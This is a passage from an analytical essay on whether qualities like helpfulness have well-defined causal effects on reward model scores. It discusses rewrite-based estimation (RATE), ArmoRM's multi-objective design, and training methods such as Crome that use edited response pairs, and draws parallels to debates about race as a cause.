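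Kohler-Hausmann also holds that discrimination is a "thick" ethical concept, the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for a concept that both describes and evaluates, such as chivalry. She argues that statistics alone can't identify discrimination, because one also needs a view about what treatment would be fair. Judging helpfulness similarly requires a view about what the user ought to get. Two researchers could agree on every fact about a response that does a pupil's homework and still disagree about whether it is helpful, and no rewriting experiment would settle their disagreement.

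The parallel has limits. Her argument depends on what race is and how societies made it, and nothing similar is true of the qualities of a text. It is also far easier to change one feature of a response without changing the others than to do the same with a person's life. For example, an editor can correct one figure and leave every other sentence as it was.

### Splitting helpfulness into parts

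This makes an earlier proposal about race attractive here. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, suggest splitting race into elements and estimating the effect of each. One of their designs exposes people to a racial cue, and the other uses differences within a racial group to study an element that can vary, such as neighbourhood or dialect. Applied to helpfulness, this would mean giving up on a single effect of helpfulness and estimating how the score changes when someone corrects an error, supplies a missing step or answers a question the response had ignored.

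Kohler-Hausmann replies that the image of a bundle suggests that the category's causal properties survive changes to individual sticks. They may not survive if they depend on how the parts fit together. The reward for a response could also depend on how its parts fit together. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point to a brief answer that contains an error, 0 to a detailed answer built on the error, 2 to a brief correct answer and 4 to a detailed correct one. Starting from the brief wrong answer, correcting the error adds 1 point and adding detail takes 1 away, so the separate effects sum to zero, but making both changes adds 3 points.

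This does not stop researchers from studying responses, because they can write all four texts, score them and report the result. Nobody can do that with the elements of a person's race. Sen and Wasow's proposal therefore works better for helpfulness than for race, the subject they designed it for, provided that researchers test combinations of edits as well as single ones. They would still have to check whether each part has the same problem as complexity, since there are many ways to "supply a missing step".

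### The quality, the rating and the score

Developers often train reward models on people's judgements of helpfulness, but a reward model can still fail to reward helpful responses, just as a broken thermometer can fail to register heat. The claim "helpfulness raises the score" can therefore be more than a description of what the score is for. Whether the claim is trivial depends on whether "helpfulness" means the quality itself, a person's rating of it or the reward model's score.

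How helpful a response is, how a rater rates it, and how a reward model scores it can disagree. Suppose a response to a lawyer cites a court case that doesn't exist. The response is unhelpful because the lawyer will be embarrassed in court. A rater who doesn't look up the case might still give the response the top rating, and a reward model trained on such ratings might also give it a high score, in which case the rating and the score would match but both would be wrong about how helpful the response is.

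If "helpfulness" means the rating, the causal claim is false for any new response. The reward model receives the prompt and the response, not what a rater thinks of them, so changing a rating from 4 to 1 would not change the score. Ratings do have an effect during training, because the developer would have trained a different reward model if the raters had judged the training responses differently. That effect on the reward model is separate from the effect of editing a response.

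If "helpfulness" means whatever the reward model scores highly, the claim is true by definition. It is worth testing only if "helpfulness" means a quality that someone can judge without the reward model.

This affects how estimates should be interpreted. Reber and colleagues expect helpfulness to have a positive effect on ArmoRM's scores, which is reasonable given what a reward model is for. But if the estimate is zero, the reward model may be bad at its job, or the rewriter may have failed to make the responses more helpful. We can't tell which from the scores alone. People who have seen the prompt would have to judge whether the rewrites differ in helpfulness.

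### A more specific instruction

Reber and colleagues have a good reply to much of this. They accept that "helpful" is ambiguous, and advise refining the instruction, for example by asking for "additional relevant information or clarification", until the rewrites look right. A researcher who does this no longer needs to change helpfulness alone, because the treatment is a kind of edit, which can affect reward.

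The suggested wording only partly solves the problem. Whether information is relevant depends on the prompt, so the rewriter still has to make the same kind of judgement as before. An instruction such as "State the oven temperature" would not require that judgement. The more an instruction describes the edit instead of naming a good quality of the result, the clearer it is what the estimate measures, but the less the estimate has to do with helpfulness in general.

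### What GPT-4o changed

Reber and colleagues applied RATE to helpfulness, using the HelpSteer responses and several reward models. As with length and complexity, the naive estimates were much larger than RATE's. Much of the gap in reward between helpful and unhelpful responses may therefore come from other differences between them. But neither this result nor the steady estimate in the earlier complexity test shows that GPT-4o's edits changed helpfulness.

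The paper includes eight randomly chosen examples, and in some of them the edits clearly did not. These three responses were originally labelled helpful. ArmoRM's scores are in brackets.

| Original | Rewritten to be unhelpful | Rewritten to be helpful again |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of a conversation about treatments for anxiety (0.164) | "There are pills and talking." (0.047) | A request for more details about what the user needs (0.040) |
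| An account of British Columbia's promise to stop changing its clocks (0.156) | A blunter account of the same thing (0.112) | A message thanking the user for sharing their thoughts (0.087) |
| "Horse racing" (0.082) | A definition of horse racing (0.050) | A more enthusiastic definition (0.046) |

RATE compares the last two columns. The "helpful" version scores lower in all three rows, so these examples count as evidence that helpfulness reduces the reward. The better explanation is that the texts in the last column aren't helpful. A request for more details doesn't help someone who wanted a summary of a conversation. ArmoRM's low scores for these texts may be correct.

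Two things seem to have gone wrong. When GPT-4o made the summary unhelpful, it removed most of the information and couldn't restore it afterwards. It also seems to have replied to some texts as if a user had sent them. The instructions that Reber and colleagues print for sentiment and length mention only the response, and if GPT-4o wasn't given the prompt here either, it couldn't determine what would help. The horse racing example fits this explanation. A two-word answer can be helpful only if the question called for one, perhaps by asking for the topic of a passage, and a rewriter without the question would naturally expand it.

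The other examples also have problems. One response has exactly the same score all three times, so GPT-4o probably returned it unchanged. The largest positive difference, 0.035, comes from the only response that was unhelpful to begin with. It says that a device called a VVM has protected over a billion people from disease. Making it more helpful raised its score by only 0.003. GPT-4o then made it unhelpful again by cutting it down to the statement that VVMs have been around since 1996, and most of the estimated effect comes from that cut.

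Across the eight examples, the average effect is 0.033 with one rewrite and 0.004 with two (standard error about 0.006). A second rewrite improved the estimate for length by removing the advantage of GPT-4o's tidier prose, but it can make the estimate for helpfulness worse because spoiling a response is easier than repairing it. For responses that start out helpful, RATE measures how much the score recovers when GPT-4o tries to repair a response it has just spoiled.

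Eight examples are too few to show how often this happened in the full data. Researchers could find out by asking people to rate the rewrites alongside the prompts, and reduce the problem by giving the rewriter the prompt and the original response.

### A helpfulness score inside the reward model

Pearl's defence of causes that nobody can change alone doesn't rely on rewriting. A reward model might compute its own estimate of helpfulness and base the final score on it. That estimate would then be a real cause of the score, even if every edit to the text that changes it also changes something else.

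ArmoRM works somewhat like this by design. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, describe how they built it. (They are a different group from the one that made HelpSteer.) They took an existing reward model and trained a new final layer that produces 19 numbers, each of which predicts a particular kind of rating. One predicts HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings, and others predict ratings of verbosity, honesty, safety or the style of computer code. A second, smaller network reads only the prompt and decides how much weight each number gets. The total is

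$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}\big)$$

where $r_i$ is one of the 19 numbers and $g_i(x)$ is its weight for prompt $x$. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Most of the 19 numbers tend to rise with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple $\lambda_i$ of the verbosity number, chosen to make the correlation with verbosity zero across a reference collection.

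Anyone with access to the model can raise the helpfulness number, leave the other 18 unchanged and recompute the total. This is Pearl's operation, and the result is exact. If the weight on helpfulness is 0.5 for a question about algebra, raising the helpfulness number by 0.2 raises the total by 0.1. If the weight is 0.1 for a question about explosives, where safety matters more, the same change raises the total by 0.02. In this sense, helpfulness has a well-defined effect on ArmoRM's score, though the size of the effect depends on the prompt.

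We learn little about responses from this effect, however. Wang and colleagues made every weight zero or positive, so the effect can't be negative, and a positive result only confirms that the model follows its own formula. The 19 numbers are also different weighted sums of the same internal activity, so an edit that raises one usually changes others too.

ArmoRM has a second helpfulness score, which predicts GPT-4's ratings in the UltraFeedback dataset. Wang and colleagues considered merging similar ratings but kept them separate because different judges had followed different instructions. "Set helpfulness to 0.8" is therefore ambiguous even in a model with labelled scores.

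In a similar dispute about race, the predominant view in causal inference now defines the effect of race as the effect of perceiving it, according to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024). ArmoRM's helpfulness score is analogous to that perception. It has a definite effect on the total score, but that doesn't establish whether it responds to actual helpfulness.

### Do the labels fit?

An independent audit of ArmoRM tried to answer that question by checking how often each of the 19 numbers was higher for the response people preferred. A number passed if this happened in at least 65 per cent of comparisons. Only one number passed on 800 comparisons from a collection published by Anthropic, while 17 passed on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and 18 passed on comparisons built from the HelpSteer2 ratings.

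The audit summarises the first result as one number in 19 predicting human judgement above chance. That overstates the failure, because several others matched people's choices 57 to 61 per cent of the time, well above chance for 800 comparisons. The helpfulness number did worse than chance, at 43 per cent, but this doesn't prove that its label is wrong. In some comparisons people had chosen the less harmful response, which can be a refusal that is also less helpful. Even a perfect measure of helpfulness would give the chosen response a lower score in those cases.

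A more serious problem is that the audit must have misnamed some of the 19 numbers. Its names include engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, none of which is on Wang and colleagues' list. The five names from HelpSteer, including helpfulness and verbosity, do match the list. The good results on HelpSteer2 are also less surprising than the audit suggests, because ArmoRM learned from the original HelpSteer ratings, which cover the same five attributes.

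The audit's most useful test compared pairs of responses to the same prompt whose ratings differed by at least 2 points on one of those five attributes and by at most 1 point on each of the other four. When the pairs differed mainly in verbosity, ArmoRM's verbosity number was higher for the more verbose response 95 per cent of the time. When they differed mainly in helpfulness, its helpfulness number was higher for the more helpful response only 67 per cent of the time, and four of its other numbers did slightly better, at 71 or 72 per cent. With about 200 pairs, those small differences could be due to chance. But the gap between the verbosity and helpfulness results is large, which suggests that ArmoRM doesn't represent helpfulness separately in the way it represents verbosity.

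In these pairs, raters saw a large difference in helpfulness and little difference in correctness, coherence, complexity or verbosity. But the two responses may have differed in ways those four ratings don't measure. For example, one may have followed the requested format while the other ignored it. The pairs therefore don't show that helpfulness can change alone.

### Looking for helpfulness in an unlabelled model

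Most reward models have a single output and no labelled parts. If a developer trained such a model only on helpfulness ratings, its estimate of helpfulness would be the score itself, so it could not cause the score. To find a separate helpfulness variable, researchers have to look at earlier stages of the model's computation.

*reward-lens* describes software that compares the internal activity contrasting responses produce in a reward model, such as helpful and unhelpful ones, and extracts a direction that separates them. Adding the helpfulness direction to the activity of Skywork, a single-output reward model, raised its score by 0.85 points for each unit added. That is about an eighth of the typical score gap between the better and worse responses in the helpfulness comparisons.

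This result is weaker than it looks. Skywork's last step is a weighted sum, so anything added to the activity just before that step raises the score in proportion to how closely the addition aligns with the weights. The software reports this alignment for six concepts, and for each the rise in score is between 2.8 and 3 times the alignment. The experiment therefore shows little beyond the alignment, which the paper describes as observational evidence.

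The six directions also don't seem to isolate the qualities they are named after. Adding the agreement or verbosity direction raised Skywork's score slightly more than adding the helpfulness direction did. Confidence and hedging are nearly opposites, yet adding their directions raised the score by similar amounts, 0.77 and 0.71. Perhaps all six directions partly reflect a broader difference between the responses Skywork scores highly and the rest. If so, adding the "helpfulness" direction changes several things at once, just as editing the text does.

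## Training a reward model on edited responses

Developers can use edited responses to train a reward model as well as to study it. If a reward model fails to penalize factual errors, a developer can add such errors to good answers and train the model to score each original above its altered copy. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) do this on a large scale in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, using a method called Crome. They released Crome in 2025 and have since revised its results.

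They call a quality causal if it should determine the reward, as factuality and relevance should, and spurious if it tends to accompany good answers without being what makes them good, as length and formatting often do. RATE instead uses double rewrites to estimate which qualities actually affect the reward.

### How Crome makes its training pairs

Crome starts with UltraFeedback, about 60,000 pairs of answers with one answer in each pair marked as preferred. For each question, Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash lists five qualities that matter and gives each a weight. When a user asked for a table of two potential causes of global warming, Gemini listed accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1). Format and length are among the paper's standard examples of spurious qualities, but they reasonably count as causal here because the user asked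 for a table.

Gemini then improves the rejected answer and worsens the preferred one, changing one quality at a time, with instructions to do so "while strictly preserving all other aspects of the original response". It made the preferred answer about global warming less accurate by writing that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter", and less complete by leaving the table's description column blank. A language model then checks whether each rewrite changed only the intended quality. Nine of the ten rewrites in this example passed.

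Crome also needs pairs that differ only in irrelevant ways. It gets them by attaching two answers to a question that neither of them addresses. For example, two summaries of the themes of a Renaissance comedy become answers to a question about electronic connections. Both are now useless, so Crome marks them as tied, however much they differ in length or style. If $\Delta$ is the gap between their scores, the training penalty is

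$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

which is smallest when the scores are equal.

These steps produce about 21 times as much data as the original collection. Crome keeps only the new pairs that a reward model trained on the original data ranks incorrectly or with low confidence. The final reward model trains on these and the original pairs, which together are about 3.5 times the original number.

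### What the training achieved

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds answers from other questions. The table gives the percentage of RewardBench comparisons in which each reward model chose the better response. All the reward models started from the same language model, Gemma-2-9B.

| Training | Model reads both answers together | Model scores each answer separately |
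|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 81.2 | 79.1 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 83.5 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 85.5 |

When the model was given both answers together, Crome's largest gains over RRM were in safety (12.4 points) and reasoning (7.1 points). When it scored them separately, Crome did 3.3 points worse than RRM on difficult chat questions. Crome was also slightly worse than both alternatives on new pairs from UltraFeedback, so its advantage appears on data unlike the original training set.

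The gains don't seem to come just from more data, since RRM stayed at about 82.5 per cent when trained on 1.5 times as many examples. The reward model also isn't merely copying Gemini, which scored 85.0 per cent when it judged the answers itself. The choice of edits matters too. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced the qualities Gemini had chosen with emoji, length, formatting, fluency and active or passive voice, average accuracy was about 4.6 points lower than with Crome.

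The tied pairs, meant to keep style from affecting the reward, had a less consistent effect. Adding them raised Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench from 3.5 points to 5.4. But they didn't improve the model's average resistance to harmless changes, such as paraphrasing a response or adding quotation marks. On reWordBench, which mostly makes such changes, the lead fell from 9.2 points to 8.1.

### Separating content from length

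Kim and colleagues turn the edits they used to diagnose length bias into training pairs. If shortening a long answer A makes a reward model switch to preferring a short answer B, they train the model to prefer B to the shortened A. They also have GPT-4o-mini write a worse version of A at about the same length, for instance by substituting wrong information, and train the model to prefer A to that version. This gave them 412,286 training pairs.

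Kim and colleagues assume that a response divides roughly into content and length, that an editor can change either while preserving the other, and that a preference between two responses of similar length reflects their content. The last assumption leaves out tone and formatting, which can differ between responses of the same length. They acknowledge that their method depends on separating content cleanly from length, and they suggest extending the method to other qualities.

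On comparisons in which people had preferred a much shorter response, the reward model's accuracy rose from 24.9 to 49.3 per cent, where chance is 50. The model no longer favoured the longer response, but it had not learned to recognise the better one. It also scored close to chance on the four parts of RewardBench, between 49 and 53 per cent. Its score on ordinary chat fell from 71.8 to 49.1 per cent, perhaps because the old score had depended partly on length.

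The new reward model was still more useful for training an assistant. The resulting assistant had a length-adjusted win rate of 37.2 per cent against Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with 19.0 per cent for an assistant trained with the old reward model, and its answers were 45 per cent shorter. Shorter answers alone don't explain the improvement, because an assistant trained with ODIN, a rival method, wrote slightly shorter answers but won only 12.2 per cent of the time.

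### Good training pairs with the wrong names

These results suggest that developers can use edits to improve a reward model even if abstract qualities such as accuracy or clarity have no single, well-defined effect.

A training pair is useful if the answer marked as better really is better. In the global warming example, Gemini made three separate rewrites of the rejected answer to improve its accuracy, completeness and clarity. All three add that greenhouse gases trap heat in the atmosphere, and the completeness and clarity versions use the same sentence to say so. The checker passed all three. These rewrites can't be used to separate the effect of clarity from that of completeness, but each one improves on the original, so it makes sense to train on them. A botched edit can be useful for the same reason. If GPT-4o-mini drops an important fact when it shortens answer A, B's win over the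 shortened A doesn't show how length affects reward, but B may well be the better answer.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edits to decide how much weight each training pair gets, rather than as examples of better or worse answers. Simple rules remove formatting, filler and similar features from the preferred answer. If this changes the current model's score a lot, the original pair gets less weight in training. On the RM-Bench benchmark, this raised a small reward model's accuracy from 69.0 to 73.1 per cent. When the weights were calculated only once, before training, accuracy was 66.4 per cent. The edits were the same in both cases, so their value depended on what the model had learned by the time it scored them. Liu and colleagues accept that some edits may remove useful content, which would matter more if they were trying to measure the effect of formatting.

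The practical reply is right about what developers need, but it supports only claims about the whole set of edits. Crome scored 87.8 per cent when trained on Gemini's edits, and 85.2 per cent when another language model, Gemma-3-27B, chose the qualities and wrote the edits. An effect found with one mix of versions may not carry over to another, as with surgery at two hospitals.

A better benchmark score also doesn't show that the reward model responds to accuracy. In most of the pairs from the global warming example, the better answer is also longer, because Gemini tends to improve answers by adding material and worsen them by removing it. The tied pairs are meant to prevent a preference for length, but the answers in them differ in length only when both are irrelevant. A model could therefore fit all the training data by rewarding length when an answer is relevant and ignoring it otherwise.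 Srivastava and colleagues similarly say that tied pairs teach a model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant.

Their results suggest that Crome did not simply learn to prefer longer relevant answers. When the correct response was at least 100 tokens shorter than the incorrect one, Crome chose it 83.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.7 per cent for RRM. But the correct response to a dangerous request is often a one-line refusal, so this gain may partly reflect the improvement in safety.

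### What generalisation requires

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out assumptions under which comparisons between some texts allow predictions about others. One, which they call latent sufficiency, is the assumption already mentioned that a smaller set of features $z$ determines the reward for a prompt $x$ and response $y$:

$$R(x,y) = R(z), \qquad z = g(x,y)$$

Here $R$ is the reward that a person implicitly assigns, and $g$ extracts the features from the text. Two responses with the same features must therefore get the same reward, which is the condition for a determinate effect. "Accuracy" can be one of the features only if all errors that make a response equally inaccurate also lower its reward equally. If a wrong date and a false explanation lower the reward by different amounts, they have to be separate features.

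Another assumption, latent positivity, is that every combination of features has some chance of appearing in the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when some combinations are rare. They generated artificial preferences from UltraFeedback's ratings, weighting truthfulness ¼ and instruction-following ¾, and varied how strongly the two were correlated in the training pairs. The table shows the reward model's accuracy on new pairs.

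| Correlation in training | Pairs like the training data | Pairs where the qualities conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

In the last column, one response in each pair is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. These pairs were harder for the reward model even when the two qualities were uncorrelated in the training data, and the gap grew from 4.8 to 9.8 points as the correlation rose. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63.

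Edits can supply combinations of features that the original data lacks, which is a good argument for training on them. Crome starts from UltraFeedback, where answers that follow instructions also tend to be truthful. Editing such an answer so that it is false but still follows the instructions adds one such combination. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting pairs of responses that differ in only one feature.

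They also assume that nothing unmeasured affects both which texts people see and which they prefer. This fails if, say, doctors ask more technical questions than other users and also like technical answers more. In another experiment, some preference labels reflected helpfulness and others harmlessness. Three reward models were 53 to 55 per cent accurate on the opposite combinations when each goal appeared only with its own type of prompt, compared with 60 to 64 per cent when goal and prompt type were unrelated. Crome's edited pairs avoid this problem because the editing instruction, rather than a user, determines which answer counts as better. But this makes the reward model depend on what Gemini selects as important.

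### Testing edits the model never trained on

An editor can fill gaps in the data only with the kinds of text it writes. Suppose that 80 per cent of an editor's inaccurate answers contain absurd explanations and 20 per cent contain wrong figures. After training, a reward model catches 95 per cent of the absurd explanations but 55 per cent of the wrong figures. On new edits by the same editor, it catches 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 55 = 87 per cent of the errors. If 90 per cent of the errors that assistants make are wrong figures and the rest are absurd explanations, it catches 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 55 = 59 per cent of those. A developer who tested the model only on the editor's responses might conclude that it had learned to reward accuracy.

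Researchers could check this by leaving some kinds of edit out of training. They might train a reward model on absurd explanations, outdated facts and misattributed quotations, then test it on wrong figures. The test edits should come from a different language model or from people, so that the reward model can't rely on one editor's habits. People would also have to confirm which answer in each test pair is more accurate. To measure how much the accuracy edits contributed, researchers could train a second reward model on the same number of edits unrelated to accuracy. If the first model did clearly better on the test, and its scores hardly changed when the new editors altered wording but not accuracy, that would be good evidence that it responds to accuracy.

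Srivastava and colleagues did not run this experiment, though two of their tests come close. In one, they replaced Gemini with Gemma-3-27B as the editor and trained a new reward model on Gemma's edits, but they did not test either model on the other editor's edits. The other test used reWordBench, which contains 23 types of change that Crome never trained on. Crome beat RRM on 21 of them, which is good evidence that Crome's resistance to irrelevant changes extends beyond Gemini's edits. But reWordBench tests whether a model ignores harmless changes, so it can't show whether Crome detects new kinds of error.

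*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) also tests reward models on four kinds of altered response from outside the training distribution. Its method was more robust to them than RRM and used about a seventh as much data. The paper attributes this to training on similar alterations, so the result doesn't establish how the method would perform on a kind of edit absent from training.

Crome's worst result on reWordBench shows how hard that is to predict. The test takes two computer programs, one better than the other, and pastes a copy of each after the end of the other, where the copy never runs. Crome was 31.1 points less accurate than RRM on these examples when both started from Gemma-2-9B, but 19.8 points more accurate when both started from another language model, Qwen2.5-7B.
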